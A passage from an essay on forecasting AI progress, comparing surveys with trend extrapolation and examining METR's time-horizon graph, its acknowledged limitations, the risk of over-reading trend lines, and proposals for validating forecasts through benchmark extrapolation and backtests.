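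A preference for other methods has more support. Brundage cited a count of at least nine surveys about future AI progress by 2015, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted twelve major ones between 2006 and 2020. Yet the 2020 experts rated several ways of collecting opinions as less important than extrapolation:

| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Combining statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
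| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Expert elicitation, such as surveys | 3.38 | 3.75 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |

Four to eight people gave each rating, so small differences mean little. Still, the experts rated extrapolation as both more important and easier than surveys, yet researchers kept producing surveys, likely because a survey can start without historical data.

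If people prefer surveys and structural models, we would not expect a good data series to replace those methods, and METR's graph hasn't. Forecasters have instead built it into larger models. AI Futures, for example, combines the time-horizon trend with assumptions about how AI will speed up research. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* used trends in inputs this way in 2023, before METR's graph existed. Part of the apparent shortage therefore comes from how people classify forecasts, since extrapolations of inputs were fairly common but appeared inside larger models.

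### The fear of over-reading

A researcher might also decide not to publish a trend line because readers would take it too seriously. Events since 2025 show that this worry is reasonable. METR's paper discusses whether its tasks represent real software work and doesn't claim that they represent work in general. Marcus objected that social media posts claimed this anyway. Witkin sees the circulation of METR's graph as a sign that flawed research can persuade even experts when it looks rigorous and supports a story they already accept.

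*How to game the METR plot* cautions that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons mostly fell during 2025. Success on one more task therefore raises a model's success rate in that range by about seven percentage points. Its author complains that people in AI safety made large changes to their timelines and research priorities on this basis, and suspects that the graph also influenced major investments, but admits to having only anecdotes.

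METR published its own list of limitations in January 2026. It estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of errors, even a perfect model would succeed only 98% of the time, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR was also wary of discussing horizons of months or years. One of its main groups of tasks contains only work that one person can do alone, while most projects that take people months involve collaboration. Two reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could therefore produce quite different trends.

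People do read too much into trend lines, but there is little sign that worry about this stopped anyone from drawing them. Brundage posted his Atari chart in 2016 without error bars, though he noted that a serious version would include them. After checking the results, he concluded that more work on short-term extrapolation could be very worthwhile. METR also published its graph with caveats.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who used straight lines on graphs to justify very short timelines. In 2026 its author wrote "It looks like I was wrong!" in a note added at the top.

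### What forecasters still rarely do

Experts in the 2020 study rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, at 4.62. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked resolved forecasts and independent validation of influential models. They want predictions compared with outcomes systematically. They also want forecasters to track many indicators continuously, because yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly.

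Their own discussion of trend extrapolation shows how few series people extend. They describe growth in training compute and rising scores on two benchmarks, but METR's time horizon is the only measure of AI capability for which they give projected dates. AI agents would complete week-long projects by the late 2020s on the long-run trend, and could do so as early as late 2026 or early 2027 on the faster recent trend. The reports about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 fit the faster trend.

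On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the two benchmarks, the scores that Sarma and colleagues cite rise from about 8% for OpenAI's o1, when the test appeared in January 2025, to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. Extending this rise on the logit scale gives about 85% for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% that autumn with tools, which usually raise the score. A forecast from two data points is crude, but anyone could have registered it a year in advance and learned from its error.

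Other public data are available for this kind of work. Epoch has separate indices for software engineering and cybersecurity, which its April 2026 comparison of curves left out. Forecasters could also register predictions for a third Epoch poll on AI use.

The largest opportunity is probably in old data. Farmer and Lafond checked thousands of forecasts of technology costs, while the record for AI consists of a few contests and surveys and a handful of time-horizon forecasts. Forecasters could run a similar backtest on the archived leaderboards of Papers with Code, which contain years of record scores on many tasks. This needs no new measurements, so it doesn't matter that the archive is no longer growing.

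Such a test would have to include benchmarks that researchers later abandoned or on which progress stalled. Otherwise it would have the same hindsight problem as Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies.
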